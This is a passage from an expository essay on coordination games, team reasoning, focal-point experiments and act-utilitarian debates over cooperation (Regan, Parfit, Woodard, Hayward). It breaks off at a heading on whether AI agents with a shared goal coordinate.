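In the fire, such preferences change nothing. The neighbours' payoffs are equal in every outcome, so there is no inequality to dislike. If both are in B, each is already doing the most they can for the other, given where the other is, so a wish to return kindness gives neither a reason to leave. Karpus and Radzvilas (2014), in *Team Reasoning and a Rank-Based Function of Team's Interests*, note that replacing each player's payoff with the average of the two leaves a Hi-Lo game unchanged. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) models loyalty as the degree to which members count the team's welfare as part of their own and find effort on its behalf less burdensome. More loyalty might stop people from leaving the work to others, but the two neighbours already care only about the result.

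One unusual change of preferences does work. Suppose neighbour 1 values an outcome by the best result that their own action could have been part of. Going to A then always counts as 2, because it is part of the plan that saves two children, and going to B always counts as 1. A is better whatever neighbour 2 does, so both going to A is the only equilibrium. The same change works in any game with a single best joint action. If the neighbours also give some weight to the number of children actually saved, both going to B stops being an equilibrium only when they give more weight to the best result their action could have been part of than to the number actually saved.

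A change of preferences can therefore predict the same behaviour as the basic form of team reasoning. But neighbour 1 must then value standing alone in room A, with nobody saved, as highly as saving two children, which is not the objective the neighbours started with. Someone with only this preference would go to A even if they knew neighbour 2 was in B, whereas a circumspect team reasoner would not. The neighbours must also rank their joint plans before they can know which action is the right part, and that is already most of what a team reasoner does.

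### Whose aim is it?

Agents with a shared objective have an obvious group aim, which is the payoff they all receive. When agents' interests only overlap, theorists have to choose the group's aim. Istrate objects that this leaves theorists far too much freedom, because they can invent a group aim to justify any joint action that nobody can improve on without making somebody else worse off.

Several writers have taken the group's aim to be maximizing the average of its members' payoffs. Karpus and Radzvilas reject this because it requires comparing one person's gains with another's and because it can sacrifice a member completely. In their example, two players get 2 each if they both cooperate, but if only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The average rises from 2 to 2.5, so the aim would require one player to accept nothing for the other's benefit.

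They propose a rule that uses only each player's ranking of the outcomes. For each player, the rule counts how many places an outcome ranks above the result that player could guarantee alone. It then selects the outcome where the smaller of the two counts is largest. In a Hi-Lo game, matching on High ranks two places above that result for both players and matching on Low ranks one place above it, so the rule selects High. In the other example, it selects mutual cooperation, which ranks one place above for both.

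The rule respects every member's interests, as Sugden also requires, but it discards information that a team may need. Rankings do not show how much better High is than Low, so the neighbours could not use them to find the two-thirds threshold. The rule can also select more than one outcome. If one joint action moves both players up two places and another moves one player up two and the other up three, both satisfy the rule, and the players lack the single best joint action that premise 4 requires.

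### When several joint actions are equally good

Premise 4 is also false in many games where the players fully agree on the aim, such as the corridor and the dropped call, so the two people cannot reach a conclusion using Gold and Sugden's argument. Gold and Sugden deliberately leave such cases aside.

Karpus and Radzvilas mention that other writers treat team reasoning as a search for a rule that would help the group to coordinate, and this broader version can handle some ties. Suppose that two people can meet at any of three places. Meeting at either of two indistinguishable places is worth 10, and meeting at the third is worth 9. The best joint actions are tied at 10, so the strict argument does not apply. But if they look for the best rule that both could follow, "pick one of the tens at random" is worth 5 on average and "go to the odd one out" is worth 9, so both should go to the third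 place. When a call drops and nothing distinguishes the two people, the best common rule is still to toss coins.

Rules can also be tied. In Gauthier's example, seeking the station that stands out was as good a rule as avoiding it. Bacharach's idea of a frame offers a way to break the tie, since people can choose only among the rules that occur to them. If neither person thinks of avoiding the obvious station, going there is the single best rule they have.

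## How do people fare in experiments?

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling reports asking acquaintances to solve matching games without talking to each other. Of 42 people who tried to name the same side of a coin as a partner, 36 said heads. At that rate, two of them would match about three times in four, compared with half the time if they chose at random. He also asked where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not agreed on a plan. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. The survey was informal, and many of the people he asked lived in New Haven, whose trains arrive at Grand Central.

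### Matching and merely picking

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, put questions like Schelling's to two groups of students. One group could give any answer, and the other tried to give the same answer as an unknown partner. Asked to name a day of the year, about 6 per cent of the first group and 44 per cent of the second chose 25 December. The share choosing heads over tails rose only from 76 to 87 per cent, because most people pick heads anyway. Asked to write down a number, 40 per cent of the second group wrote 1, which was not the most common answer in the first group.

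People settled on 1 in the number task, which they would not have done if they had only been predicting what others would pick. This is a problem for Lewis's explanation of focal points. He thought that when nothing else separates the options, people take whichever one catches their attention, as a shopper choosing among similar toothpastes might take the brightest packet. Others can foresee this and choose the same option.

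In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (2010) found more cases of this kind. They also asked people to guess what others would pick, and the most common guesses differed from the most common choices in the matching games. But in many other games, both studies found that people trying to match made much the same choices as the pickers.

One of the 2010 games offered four makes of car: Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar. Players chose Ford most often. If both players follow the rule "name the ordinary make", they are certain to match, whereas "name a luxury make" gives them a one-in-three chance. This looks like team reasoning in its broader form, where people look for the best rule that both could follow.

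But people who reason only one step ahead could also end up with Ford. Suppose a player sees two options, "the ordinary make" and "a luxury make", and expects the other player to choose between them at random. The player then has a one-half chance of matching by choosing Ford, but only a one-sixth chance with any particular luxury make. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, point out that researchers have interpreted essentially the same behaviour differently. In two experiments, people had to match on a segment of a disc, and shading made one segment unique. Andreas Blume and Uri Gneezy took their results as evidence of limited reasoning depth, while Vincent Crawford and his co-authors took theirs as evidence of team reasoning.

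### A difference of ten cents

Focal points work much less well when the players have even slightly different interests. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, gave pairs of people a choice between two options labelled X and Y. When a match on either paid both players $5, they mostly chose X and matched 64 per cent of the time. In the other versions, one player earned more from a match on X and the other earned more from a match on Y:

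| Payments for a match | Share of pairs matching |
|---|---|
| $5 each | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 47% |

With a difference of ten cents, the players matched less often than if they had tossed coins. Limited reasoning depth can explain why. Suppose each player expects the other to insist on their own favourite with probability 60 per cent. If a match pays $5.10 to the player whose favourite is chosen and $5 to the other, giving way has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 5 = $3 and insisting has one of 0.4 × 5.10 = $2.04, so both give way and fail to match. If the payments are $10 and $5, insisting is worth $4 and giving way is still worth $3, so both insist and again fail to match. In practice, some pairs still match because some players reason further than others.

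Another version used two Chicago skyscrapers instead of X and Y. Its instructions, reproduced in Crawford and colleagues' web appendix, ask readers to "imagine" being paired with a University of Chicago student. The answers therefore show what people think they would do, which may differ from what they would do for money.

If the players in the ten-cent game had cared only about their combined earnings, both would have valued either match at $10.10, and the game would have been a plain matching game. The experiment therefore shows that focal points are fragile when interests nearly coincide, but it does not show that they are fragile within a team.

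Focal points may also be less fragile than these results suggest. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, describe a 2013 study by Isoni and co-authors, who presented games with the same structure as bargaining problems. Pairs did better than chance even when their interests conflicted, though not as well as when they coincided. Team reasoning does not predict that a conflict of interest would weaken the focal point, and Crawford and colleagues' model of limited reasoning does not predict that the focal point would still help despite the conflict.

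The way payoffs are described affects coordination even when people have no conflict of interest. *Coordination and Focality Under Gain-Loss Framing* (Poulsen and Saral, 2017) found that people were less likely to use a focal point when payoffs were described as losses instead of gains. Higher stakes made people more likely to use the focal point, but this effect was weaker for losses.

### Why do people choose High?

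People rarely have trouble with a Hi-Lo game. Karpus and Radzvilas report that in the games Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden ran, over 90 per cent of choices were for High, including in a version where High paid 10 and Low paid 9. In stag hunts played once, only slightly more than 60 per cent of people choose the stag, because hunting it alone is risky and a hare is safe.

Team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory can both explain why people choose High. In cognitive hierarchy theory, the least sophisticated players choose at random, and High is the best reply to them. To separate the two explanations, experimenters need a game in which the best joint action is not the best reply to a random partner.

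Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden tested games with several equally good options and a slightly worse one. In one typical game, players could match on any of four options worth 10 or on a fifth worth 9, and the labels gave them no easy way to tell the 10s apart. As with the three meeting places worth 10, 10 and 9, a team reasoner should choose the 9. Someone who expects their partner to choose at random should choose a 10, since every option is equally likely to produce a match.

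In Amsterdam, large majorities chose the 9, but in Nottingham people chose all five options about equally often, which neither theory predicts. The experimenters suspected that other games in the same session caused the difference. Between the Hi-Lo games, participants played matching games in which every match was equally good. In Amsterdam, the focal points in those games were labelled as odd ones out, which may have given people the idea of looking for the odd one out in the Hi-Lo games. If so, people may use team reasoning only when the right rule occurs to them, as Bacharach's theory of frames suggests. But the experimenters came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and the two experiments differed in other ways.

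### A game where caution and teamwork differ

Bardsley and Ule used a game that the economist Herbert Gintis had proposed. Two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If they choose the same number, each wins that amount. If they choose different numbers, each loses the larger of the two. This is a common-interest game, and the best joint action is for both to choose 10.

Against a partner who picks at random, 10 is the worst choice. A player who chooses it wins 10 one time in ten and loses 10 otherwise, for an average loss of 8. The best replies are 2 and 3, with an average loss of 5.2. Gintis had predicted that team reasoning would fail completely in this game.

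Bardsley and Ule ran the game in Amsterdam with 44 people, who each received 15 euros and could lose some of it. When both players chose freely, 64 per cent chose 10, and only 7 per cent chose 2 or 3. At those rates, a player who chose 10 would win 10 about 64 per cent of the time and lose 10 otherwise, for an average gain of nearly 3. Every other number lost money on average.

The same people also played a version in which a computer chose their partner's number at random. Only six of the 44 chose 10 in this version. The most common choice was 1, although 2 and 3 are slightly better replies to a random number. Two thirds of participants changed their number between the two versions, so most were evidently not treating a human partner as a random one. Even if a choice of 1 against a human partner is counted as a failed attempt at the best reply to a random number, only 16 per cent of choices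 would fit the theory that people treat their partner as random.

People might have chosen 10 just because it is a prominent number. To check this, Bardsley and Ule ran three more versions with 90 new participants, in which the best number to match on was 7, 8 or 5. Players had to do arithmetic to find it. In one version, a match on a prime number paid its full value and a match on any other number paid half, so the best match was on 7. Bardsley and Ule expected that harder arithmetic would make people doubt their partners and play safe.

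| Best number | Chose it with a human partner | Chose a best reply to a random partner |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 46% | 7% |
| 8 | 50% | 4% |
| 5 | 50% | 25% |

These players then played again, knowing that a computer had set their partner's number to the best joint choice. They no longer had to guess whether their partner would choose well, but only 44 of the 90 found the best number, as many as had chosen it with a human partner. Many of the failures therefore probably came from the arithmetic and not from doubts about the partner. Of the players who found the best number this time, 83 per cent had also chosen it with a human partner.

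Doubts about the partner still had some effect. Of the 35 people who changed their number between the two versions, 26 chose a lower one with the human partner, which put less money at risk. Team reasoning alone does not predict this. The idea that most people reason as a team and a few allow for a partner's mistakes fits the results better.

A supporter of limited reasoning depth could still argue that the least sophisticated players go for the largest prize instead of choosing at random. Anyone who made a best reply to them would then choose 10 in the first experiment. But this assumption removes much of the theory's content. Faillo and colleagues similarly object that building team reasoning into the behaviour of the least sophisticated players would trivialise the theory.

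### When the best joint action costs the individual something

In *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) tested team reasoning in games where the players did not share an objective. In each game, one combination of choices gave the pair the highest total payoff, but either player could earn more by switching to a different choice. The 81 participants, mostly students in Leicester, played for money.

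In the first experiment, each participant was given a short story and chose how much money to assign to themselves and to a partner. When the story was about two friends collecting for charity, about 59 per cent chose £5 for themselves and £6 for the partner, and 35 per cent chose £6 for themselves and £4 for the partner. When the story was about playing poker on the internet, only 22 per cent chose the option with the highest total, and 59 per cent chose the one that gave themselves the most.

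The story clearly affected what people did, but Sugden (2008), in *Nash equilibrium team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory*, objected that this experiment cannot distinguish team reasoning from a simple wish to benefit both people. The first option in the charity story adds £11 to the pair's total and the second adds £10, whatever the partner does, so someone who cares about the total can choose the first without asking what "we" should do.

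The second experiment does not have this weakness. Participants played five games without stories, each with three options. If both players chose C, the pair got the highest total. The only equilibrium was for both to choose E. The last column below, worked out from the payoffs, gives the option that would earn a player most on average against a partner who chose at random:

| Game | Chose C | Chose D | Chose E | Best against a random partner |
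|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 32% | 15% | D |
| 2 | 57% | 4% | 40% | E |
| 3 | 56% | 40% | 5% | C or D |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 7% | C |
| 5 | 54% | 0% | 46% | E |

A majority chose C in every game. At least three quarters of them expected their partner to choose it too, though someone with that expectation who cared only about their own money would have chosen something else. Most of the others chose the best reply to a partner who picks at random. The equilibrium option was popular only in games 2 and 5, where it was also that best reply. C was most popular in game 4, where it was both the best reply to a random choice and the option team reasoning recommends. This fits Sugden's suggestion that some participants were team reasoners while others reasoned to a limited depth.

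Faillo and colleagues caution that these games may have been too complicated. People who find a table of nine outcomes hard to think about may fall back on simple methods that they would not use in an easier game.

Their own experiments used simpler games with three ways to match. Two were mirror images of each other, so players had no way to agree on one of them, which made the third the best choice for the pair. People were more likely to choose the third if it paid the two players more equally than the others did. They were less likely to choose it if matching on either of the others would have paid both players more, as with the 9 among the tens. Faillo and colleagues conclude that no single theory is likely to explain how people coordinate, because different games prompt different kinds of reasoning. A team with a shared objective has no unequal payoffs, but its members may still overlook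 a slightly worse option that would be much easier to agree on.

### Larger groups

These experiments all used pairs, but Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied groups of 14 to 16 people who repeatedly chose an effort level from 1 to 7. Each person's reward depended partly on the lowest effort in the group, much as a convoy's speed depends on its slowest ship. Each player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each player therefore earned $1.30 per round if everyone chose 7, and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. Everyone choosing the same level is an equilibrium, whichever level it is.

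In the first round, many people chose high effort levels, but at least one person in every group did not. The others then cut their effort to avoid wasting it. By the tenth round, the lowest effort was 1 in all seven groups, and about 72 per cent of players chose 1. When the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs reached 7.

Group size matters so much because one cautious player is enough to spoil everyone's effort. Suppose each of the other players independently chooses 7 with probability *q* and 1 otherwise. A player who chooses 7 gets $1.30 if all the others do too and 10 cents if anyone does not, while a player who chooses 1 always gets 70 cents. Choosing 7 therefore pays more on average only if the chance that all the others choose it is above one half. That requires *q* to be above 50 per cent in a pair and above 95 per cent in a group of 15. MobLab, which makes classroom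 versions of such games, calls this uncertainty about what other rational players will do "strategic risk".

Each player pays for their own effort in this game, so the players do not share an objective. If they all cared only about the group's total earnings, a wasted effort would still cost 60 cents, but a successful one would be worth $1.20 to each of the 15 members, or $18 in all. A player should then choose 7 if the chance that all the others do so is above one in thirty, which requires a *q* of only about 78 per cent. A team with a shared objective would therefore find high effort easier to sustain than these groups did, though its members would still need more confidence in each other as the team grew.

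Large groups can do better if they start small. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, the economist Roberto Weber (2006) began with pairs, who usually coordinate well, and slowly added new members who knew how the group had played so far. Some of these groups still coordinated on high effort after growing to 12 people, whereas groups that started at that size did not. A newcomer who has seen everyone choose high effort has good reason to expect it again, and the existing members know that the newcomer has seen it. This works only while effort stays high, because newcomers who see low effort have just as much reason to expect more of it.

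### Bystanders

In the example of a power cut in a block of flats, each resident should become less likely to phone as the number of residents grows, because someone else may already be phoning. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested a more serious case. Students in separate rooms talked over an intercom until one of the voices, actually a recording, seemed to be having a seizure. Some participants believed that only they could hear it, and others believed that one or four other people could too.

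| Other listeners | Participants who sought help during the seizure | Chance that at least one would have, if all behaved this way independently |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| One | 62% | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 84% |

People were much less likely to help when they thought others could, but the figures in the last column, calculated from the second, are almost constant. By this calculation, a victim would have been about as safe with five listeners as with one. The result is hypothetical because the other listeners were recordings, and real ones might not have acted independently.

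A team would still have done better. If each extra call for help took away only 1 per cent of the value of a rescue, five listeners following the same rule would do best if each sought help with probability 0.68, more than twice the rate in the experiment. At least one of them would then act more than 99 per cent of the time. Coordination cannot fully explain the shortfall, because 15 per cent of the people who thought they were alone also did not seek help during the seizure. Stepping in may be embarrassing or frightening, and only the person who does it has to bear that. Like the effort game, the experiment combines a coordination problem with a private reason to leave the job to somebody else.

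### Learning from a failed attempt

Haller and Crawford's theory depends on players noticing what a failed attempt has revealed, such as which option neither of them has tried. In *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games*, Blume and Gneezy (2000) tested whether people do this. They found evidence that people learn optimally, but only when the task was simple and the players had little irrelevant information.

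Blume and Gneezy also found that people did not always use the best strategy even when there was only one. A player who has found it may therefore have a partner who has not. With three options, a player who picks the untried one will fail to match a partner who repeats an earlier choice. If the partner is likely to stick with their first choice, the player does best to copy it.

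## What does this mean for moral theories that tell everyone to do the most good?

According to act utilitarianism, an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences for everyone affected. People who all accept this theory and agree about what is good have a shared objective. Their case tests whether good aims are enough to reach the best outcome, because selfishness cannot explain a failure. In the cases philosophers discuss, the agents usually also know what every joint action would lead to, so they are not making the kind of factual mistake that causes the unilateralist's curse.

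### Can act utilitarians rely on one another?

Hodgson argued in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) that perfectly rational act utilitarians who knew this about one another would lose the benefits of promising. Suppose Ruth promises to meet Tom at noon, and the meeting does some good only if both turn up. Ruth gives the promise no weight of its own, so she will go only if Tom is likely to be there. Tom knows this, and will go only if Ruth is likely to be there. Each could have a reason to go if the other expected them to, but the promise gives neither a basis for that expectation. Hodgson thought truth-telling would break down in the same way, because information does good only if the hearer believes it.

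Lewis replied in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972) that act utilitarians could know more about one another than Hodgson allowed, including that they generally tell the truth when it is useful to inform people. Such knowledge is consistent with their being rational utilitarians, though not implied by it, because a speaker whom people expect to be truthful usually does the most good by telling the truth. This truthfulness then sustains the expectation, as in any convention.

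Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, agrees that act utilitarians may be able to use promises and agreements, but denies that this is certain. The philosopher J. L. Mackie imagined two English speakers about to collide on a pavement. One calls out "Go to your left!" and Mackie thought the other would obey, since both want only to get past. Regan answers that this works because people already use words to communicate. Without that practice, the listener would have better reason to think the speaker was just enjoying making a noise.

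Hodgson also argued that a ruler known to be an act utilitarian could not deter crime. Punishing the last possible offence would deter nobody, so the ruler would leave it unpunished. Everyone can predict this, so punishing the second-last offence would deter nobody either, and so on back to the first. Regan found that this argument tacitly assumes that nothing the ruler does can change what offenders expect. If that were true, punishment could not deter anyone, and the ruler would be right to withhold it. If it is false, an early punishment may lead people to expect more, and the argument fails.

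### Two people and two buttons

Regan's own objection to act utilitarianism does not depend on what people expect. Two agents called Whiff and Poof each have a button, and neither can influence the other. The value of the outcome is:

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

This is a Hi-Lo game. If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, each has acted rightly according to act utilitarianism, because pushing alone would have reduced the value from 6 to 0. Yet together they have produced the second-best outcome. They would also have acted rightly if both had pushed, so the theory allows the best outcome but does not guarantee it.

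Regan accepts that Whiff and Poof should both push, but points out that this does not follow from act utilitarianism. Under that theory, whether an act is right depends on what the other agent actually does, so if Poof does not push, for whatever reason, Whiff should not push either.

If each agent assigns even odds to the other pushing, both will push here, but this method does not work in general. Suppose the outcome is worth 5 instead of 0 when only Whiff pushes. With even odds, Whiff expects 7.5 from pushing and 3 from not pushing, while Poof expects 5 from pushing and 5.5 from not pushing. So Whiff pushes and Poof does not, and the outcome is worth 5, less than if neither had pushed. Dynamic deliberation can also settle on the worse equilibrium.

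Even an agreement may not help. If Whiff and Poof agree to push and then both break the agreement, each has still done the best thing given what the other did. Breaking the agreement might weaken people's trust in agreements, but only if they had any to begin with.

The same difficulty can affect a whole society. In an example from Gerald Barnes, a dictator will fall if at least 500 of 1,000 citizens rise up spontaneously, but any smaller revolt will end in executions. If nobody rises up, every citizen has acted rightly according to act utilitarianism, because a lone rebel would have died for nothing. Jan Narveson suggested that someone could start a revolt by running through the streets with a gun. This would work only if enough others followed, and Regan argues that act utilitarianism does not ensure they would.

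Peter Singer and others proposed giving each participant credit for an equal share of what the group achieves. Regan tests this proposal with 100 people, any 60 of whom can produce a joint benefit. Anyone who stays out can do 1 unit of good alone. If the benefit is worth 110 units and 99 people are already taking part, the last person's share would be 1.1, so under this proposal that person should join, although joining adds nothing to the benefit. If the benefit is worth 50 units and 59 people are taking part, the next person's share would be about 0.83, so that person should stay out, although joining would secure all 50 units.

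### A theory for any number of followers

A simple remedy would be the rule "do your part in the best joint action". If Whiff and Poof both follow it, they both push. But if Poof does not push, Whiff turns an outcome worth 6 into one worth 0 by following the rule.

Regan therefore looks for a theory that works however many people follow it. He calls a theory adaptable if, in every situation, the agents who do what it requires produce the best outcome they can as a group, given how everyone else behaves. Act utilitarianism fails this test when both agents follow it, and the rule about the best joint action fails when only one does.

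Regan proves that no theory can be adaptable if it is concerned only with which acts people perform:

1. Suppose there is such a theory. For anything Poof might do, it must allow Whiff to push, not to push, or to do either, and Whiff satisfies the theory by doing anything it allows.
2. Suppose Poof does not push. If Whiff satisfied the theory by pushing, the outcome would be worth 0, and Whiff alone could have raised it to 6. An adaptable theory rules this out, so it must allow Whiff only not to push.
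3. By the same reasoning, if Whiff does not push, the theory must allow Poof only not to push.
4. So if neither pushes, both satisfy the theory. But together they could have produced 10 instead of 6, so the theory is not adaptable after all.

An adaptable theory must therefore require something besides the right act. Regan's deliberately silly example is a theory that requires an agent whose partner does not push to also not push, and to think of a higher number than the partner does. Two agents cannot each think of a higher number than the other, so they cannot both satisfy the theory by leaving their buttons alone.

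### Co-operative utilitarianism

Regan's serious proposal is that agents should look for partners. Under co-operative utilitarianism, each agent takes two steps:

1. Identify the other agents who are willing and able to co-operate in producing the best outcome.
2. Do your part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will act.

If Whiff and Poof identify each other as co-operators, they both push. If Poof refuses to co-operate, Whiff is the only co-operator and should not push. Regan's theory resembles Bacharach's circumspect team reasoning, but Regan's agents have to find out who is co-operating. Bacharach's need to know only how likely people are to think as team members.

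Co-operators need accurate beliefs about each other as well as goodwill. Poof may want the best outcome but wrongly believe that Whiff is selfish and will not push. Poof will then not push, and Whiff's best response is not to push either. Whiff therefore has to consider what Poof believes about Whiff, what Poof believes about Whiff's beliefs, and so on. Regan does not require the agents to hold infinitely many beliefs. They must want the best outcome, understand the situation, and know that their partners do both, and they must not have false beliefs at any higher level.

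This makes the theory look circular. Whiff should count Poof as a co-operator only if Poof correctly counts Whiff as one, which in turn depends on whether Whiff correctly counts Poof. The economist Roy Harrod had suggested a similar theory, and the philosopher Jonathan Harrison dismissed it as either circular or self-contradictory. To show that it need not be, Regan designed a procedure that each agent can follow separately. In outline, it works like this:

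1. Start by treating everyone else as a co-operator, apart from people who will not act on their own conclusions.
2. Work out the best plan for the current group, given how everyone outside it will behave.
3. Check whether any member has made a mistake in the steps so far. If so, remove everyone who has and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, check whether any other member is going back to step 2. If so, remove those who are not and go back as well. If nobody is, carry out your part of the plan.

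Telling agents to check for mistakes at the current step would be circular, because what counted as a mistake for Whiff would depend on what counted as one for Poof. Regan avoids this by having agents check only for mistakes at earlier steps, then ask what the others are actually doing next. The procedure ends after a finite number of steps, and Regan proves that the agents who correctly follow it identify one another and produce the best outcome they can as a group.

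One small coordination problem remains. Once only true co-operators are left, the procedure lets them either all act or all go back for another check, but does not determine which. If one acts while another goes back, both have broken the rule in step 4. People who try to follow the procedure can therefore fail, but this does not break the guarantee, because Regan explicitly limits the theory to agents who succeed.

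### Parfit's reply

Parfit (1988) thinks this complicated theory is unnecessary. In *What We Together Do*, he defends act consequentialism, which is act utilitarianism without any particular view of which consequences are good. He first separates two meanings of "right". An act is objectively right if the agent ought to do it given all the relevant facts, and subjectively right if they ought to do it given what they have reason to believe.

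For example, floodwater is rising in a mine, and ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, with equal probability. Closing gate 1 saves all ten if they are in A and none if they are in B. Closing gate 2 does the reverse. Closing gate 3 saves nine wherever they are. Closing gate 3 is subjectively right, because it saves nine for certain, while closing either of the others saves five on average. It is also certain to be objectively wrong, because closing one of the other gates would have saved all ten.

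Parfit takes Regan's complaint to be about objective rightness, and answers it by applying act consequentialism to groups as well as to individuals. If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, each acts rightly, because neither could have done better alone. But they act wrongly as a group, because together they could have done better. This is no more contradictory than saying that several people are each weak but strong together. Parfit compares outcomes to a landscape in which better outcomes are higher. Individuals can move across it only like rooks, but a group can also move diagonally, like a queen. When neither agent pushes, they are on a lower peak and can reach the summit only by a diagonal move.

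If a group has acted wrongly, it does not follow that anyone deserves blame, since in Parfit's view only individuals can deserve it. Some people may object that a group is not an agent and so cannot act wrongly. Parfit answers that, in that case, it is not a flaw in act consequentialism that it does not cover what the group should do.

None of this settles what Whiff should do, but Parfit thinks that subjective rightness does. Each agent should maximise expected goodness, given what they can predict about the other. In the two-button case, each can predict that the other will push, because the best outcome stands out. Parfit denies that this is circular, because the prediction can come from outside the theory, just as people can predict that most others will call heads.

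An outcome can even stand out because it is worse than the others. In Parfit's example, two people on a rescue mission each have three options, and the number of lives saved is:

| | Rescuer 2 chooses A | Rescuer 2 chooses B | Rescuer 2 chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rescuer 1 chooses A** | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Rescuer 1 chooses B** | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **Rescuer 1 chooses C** | 0 | 0 | 10 |

B and C are better than A, but they are equally good, so neither stands out. A stands out because it is the only good outcome without an equal, so both rescuers should choose it and save nine people. As with the three meeting places, picking at random between B and C would save only five people on average.

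Parfit's solution therefore depends on evidence about what people notice, and the experiments with similar payoffs in Amsterdam and Nottingham gave conflicting results. Two agents who knew only that they were both act consequentialists would have no such evidence, so they would be in the position Hodgson described.

Evidence can also mislead. Parfit imagines a credible joker who tells each agent that the other will choose the second-best option. In the two-button case, each agent should then not push if the other now seems less than three-eighths likely to push. They miss the best outcome, but Parfit blames the joker, not the theory. People who ignored such evidence would sometimes do better, but he thinks they would more often do worse.

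### Is either agent at fault?

Several philosophers are dissatisfied with any theory that implies a group can act wrongly even when every member acts rightly. *Evaluating the Uncooperativeness Solution to the Mismatch Problem* discusses one of their remedies. Suppose Vincent and Virgil are the only voters in an election. The best outcome is that both vote for Professor Beneficent, the second-best is that both vote for Dr Mediocre, and the worst is a tie. Both vote for Mediocre, and each would have done so whatever the other did. Michael Zimmerman holds that they act wrongly because they are inflexible. Frank Jackson, Brian Kierland and Felix Pinkert criticize their characters instead of their acts.

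The paper's reply is an example in which two men use a faulty voting machine that accepts only matching votes. To cast a vote, both must press the same button halfway, which unlocks it, and then press it fully. They both start by pressing Mediocre, so neither can then vote for Beneficent. But each would have voted for Beneficent if the other had, because the machine allows nothing else. Neither is uncooperative in this sense, although together they could have elected the better candidate.

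Defenders of the remedy can answer that the fault came earlier, since each man would have pressed Mediocre halfway even if the other had pressed Beneficent. The paper accepts this but objects that it covers only part of a longer act. This objection is weak if the first half of the act settled the result. Parfit's joker is a bigger problem for the remedy. The paper counts people as uncooperative if they would not have done their part even if everyone else had. Two agents deceived by the joker fit this definition because neither can see what the other is doing, yet both are fully willing to cooperate.

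### Reasons that come from a group

Woodard (2003) argues in *Group-Based Reasons for Action* that people can have a reason to do something because it is part of a good group action. In the same way, someone can have a reason to refuse one cigarette because refusing is part of a good plan to quit. Regan and Hurley accept such reasons only when enough of the others are willing to co-operate, a condition Woodard rejects.

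Woodard's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. George, a newly qualified chemist with a young family, can find work only in developing chemical weapons. If he refuses the job, another chemist will do it just as well. The consequences of George's own choice favour accepting, but the best thing the chemists could do together is to refuse such work. Woodard thinks this gives George a reason to refuse, even though the others will not.

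Woodard can deny that Whiff should push alone and bring about the worst outcome, because on his view the two kinds of reason compete. Group-based reasons are usually weak when others will not co-operate, so the consequences of the individual act can outweigh them. But he gives no method for weighing the two kinds of reason against each other. He also admits that his view may give people reasons to take part in a great many group actions that will never happen, and he has not decided whether to accept this or restrict the view.

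The example is less relevant to agents with a shared objective, because the other chemists do not share George's aim. Members of a team are all willing to do their part, though error or doubt may prevent them.

### The altruist's dilemma

In *Doing Our “Best”?*, Hayward describes a graduate, Henry, who wants to do as much good as possible. A fictional advice organisation tells him to earn money and give it to charity, because political reform would need many people's efforts and is unlikely to succeed. But it gives the same advice to many other graduates, who together could have made reform likely.

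Suppose there are ten graduates. Each can do 1 unit of good through charity, or they can achieve a political reform worth 100 units if all ten choose politics. If they all choose charity, they do 10 units of good, and none of them can improve on this alone. Suppose Henry treats the others' choices as independent and gives each an even chance of choosing politics. The chance that all nine do is then 1 in 512, so the expected good from his choosing politics is about 0.2 units, compared with 1 from charity. If all ten reason this way, they end up with the worse outcome. Henry should choose politics only if he thinks each of the others is at least 60 per cent likely to do so.

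Hayward argues that if the organisation has most reason to send its followers into politics, they must already have most reason to go, because it cannot be wrong for people to do what it would be right to make them do. An act utilitarian can resist this step because an organisation that could move all ten at once would have an option that none of them has alone, so its best choice need not be Henry's best choice.

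Following team reasons, meaning reasons to do one's part in the best joint action, is best only if enough others do the same. The coordination problem therefore returns when agents choose which kind of reason to follow. Hayward thinks both kinds are genuine and neither always takes priority. He suggests that people develop habits such as solidarity, and support laws that encourage co-operation, so that they can rely on one another. Once Henry can predict that the others will choose politics, both kinds of reason favour joining them.

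### Where the parties differ

All four philosophers agree that Whiff and Poof would do best if both pushed. If neither pushes, Regan holds that at least one of them has failed to do what the correct theory requires. Parfit holds that the pair acted wrongly but neither individual did, at least objectively. Woodard holds that each had a group-based reason to push, and that whether they should have pushed depends on the strength of that reason. Hayward holds that each had a team reason to push but also a reason to respond to what the other was likely to do.

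If Poof is certain not to push, Regan and Parfit see no reason for Whiff to push. Woodard sees a reason, though usually a weak one. Hayward thinks Whiff can reasonably respond to Poof's expected behaviour if Poof has no interest in acting morally, but still has a team reason to push if Poof is another rational altruist.

Regan says the rival utilitarian theories tend to give the same advice in practice, and that the dispute is mainly about which is best as a theory. George's case is an exception. Woodard would have him refuse the job, while an act utilitarian who expected another chemist to do the same work just as well would have him accept.

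## Do AI agents with the same goal coordinate?

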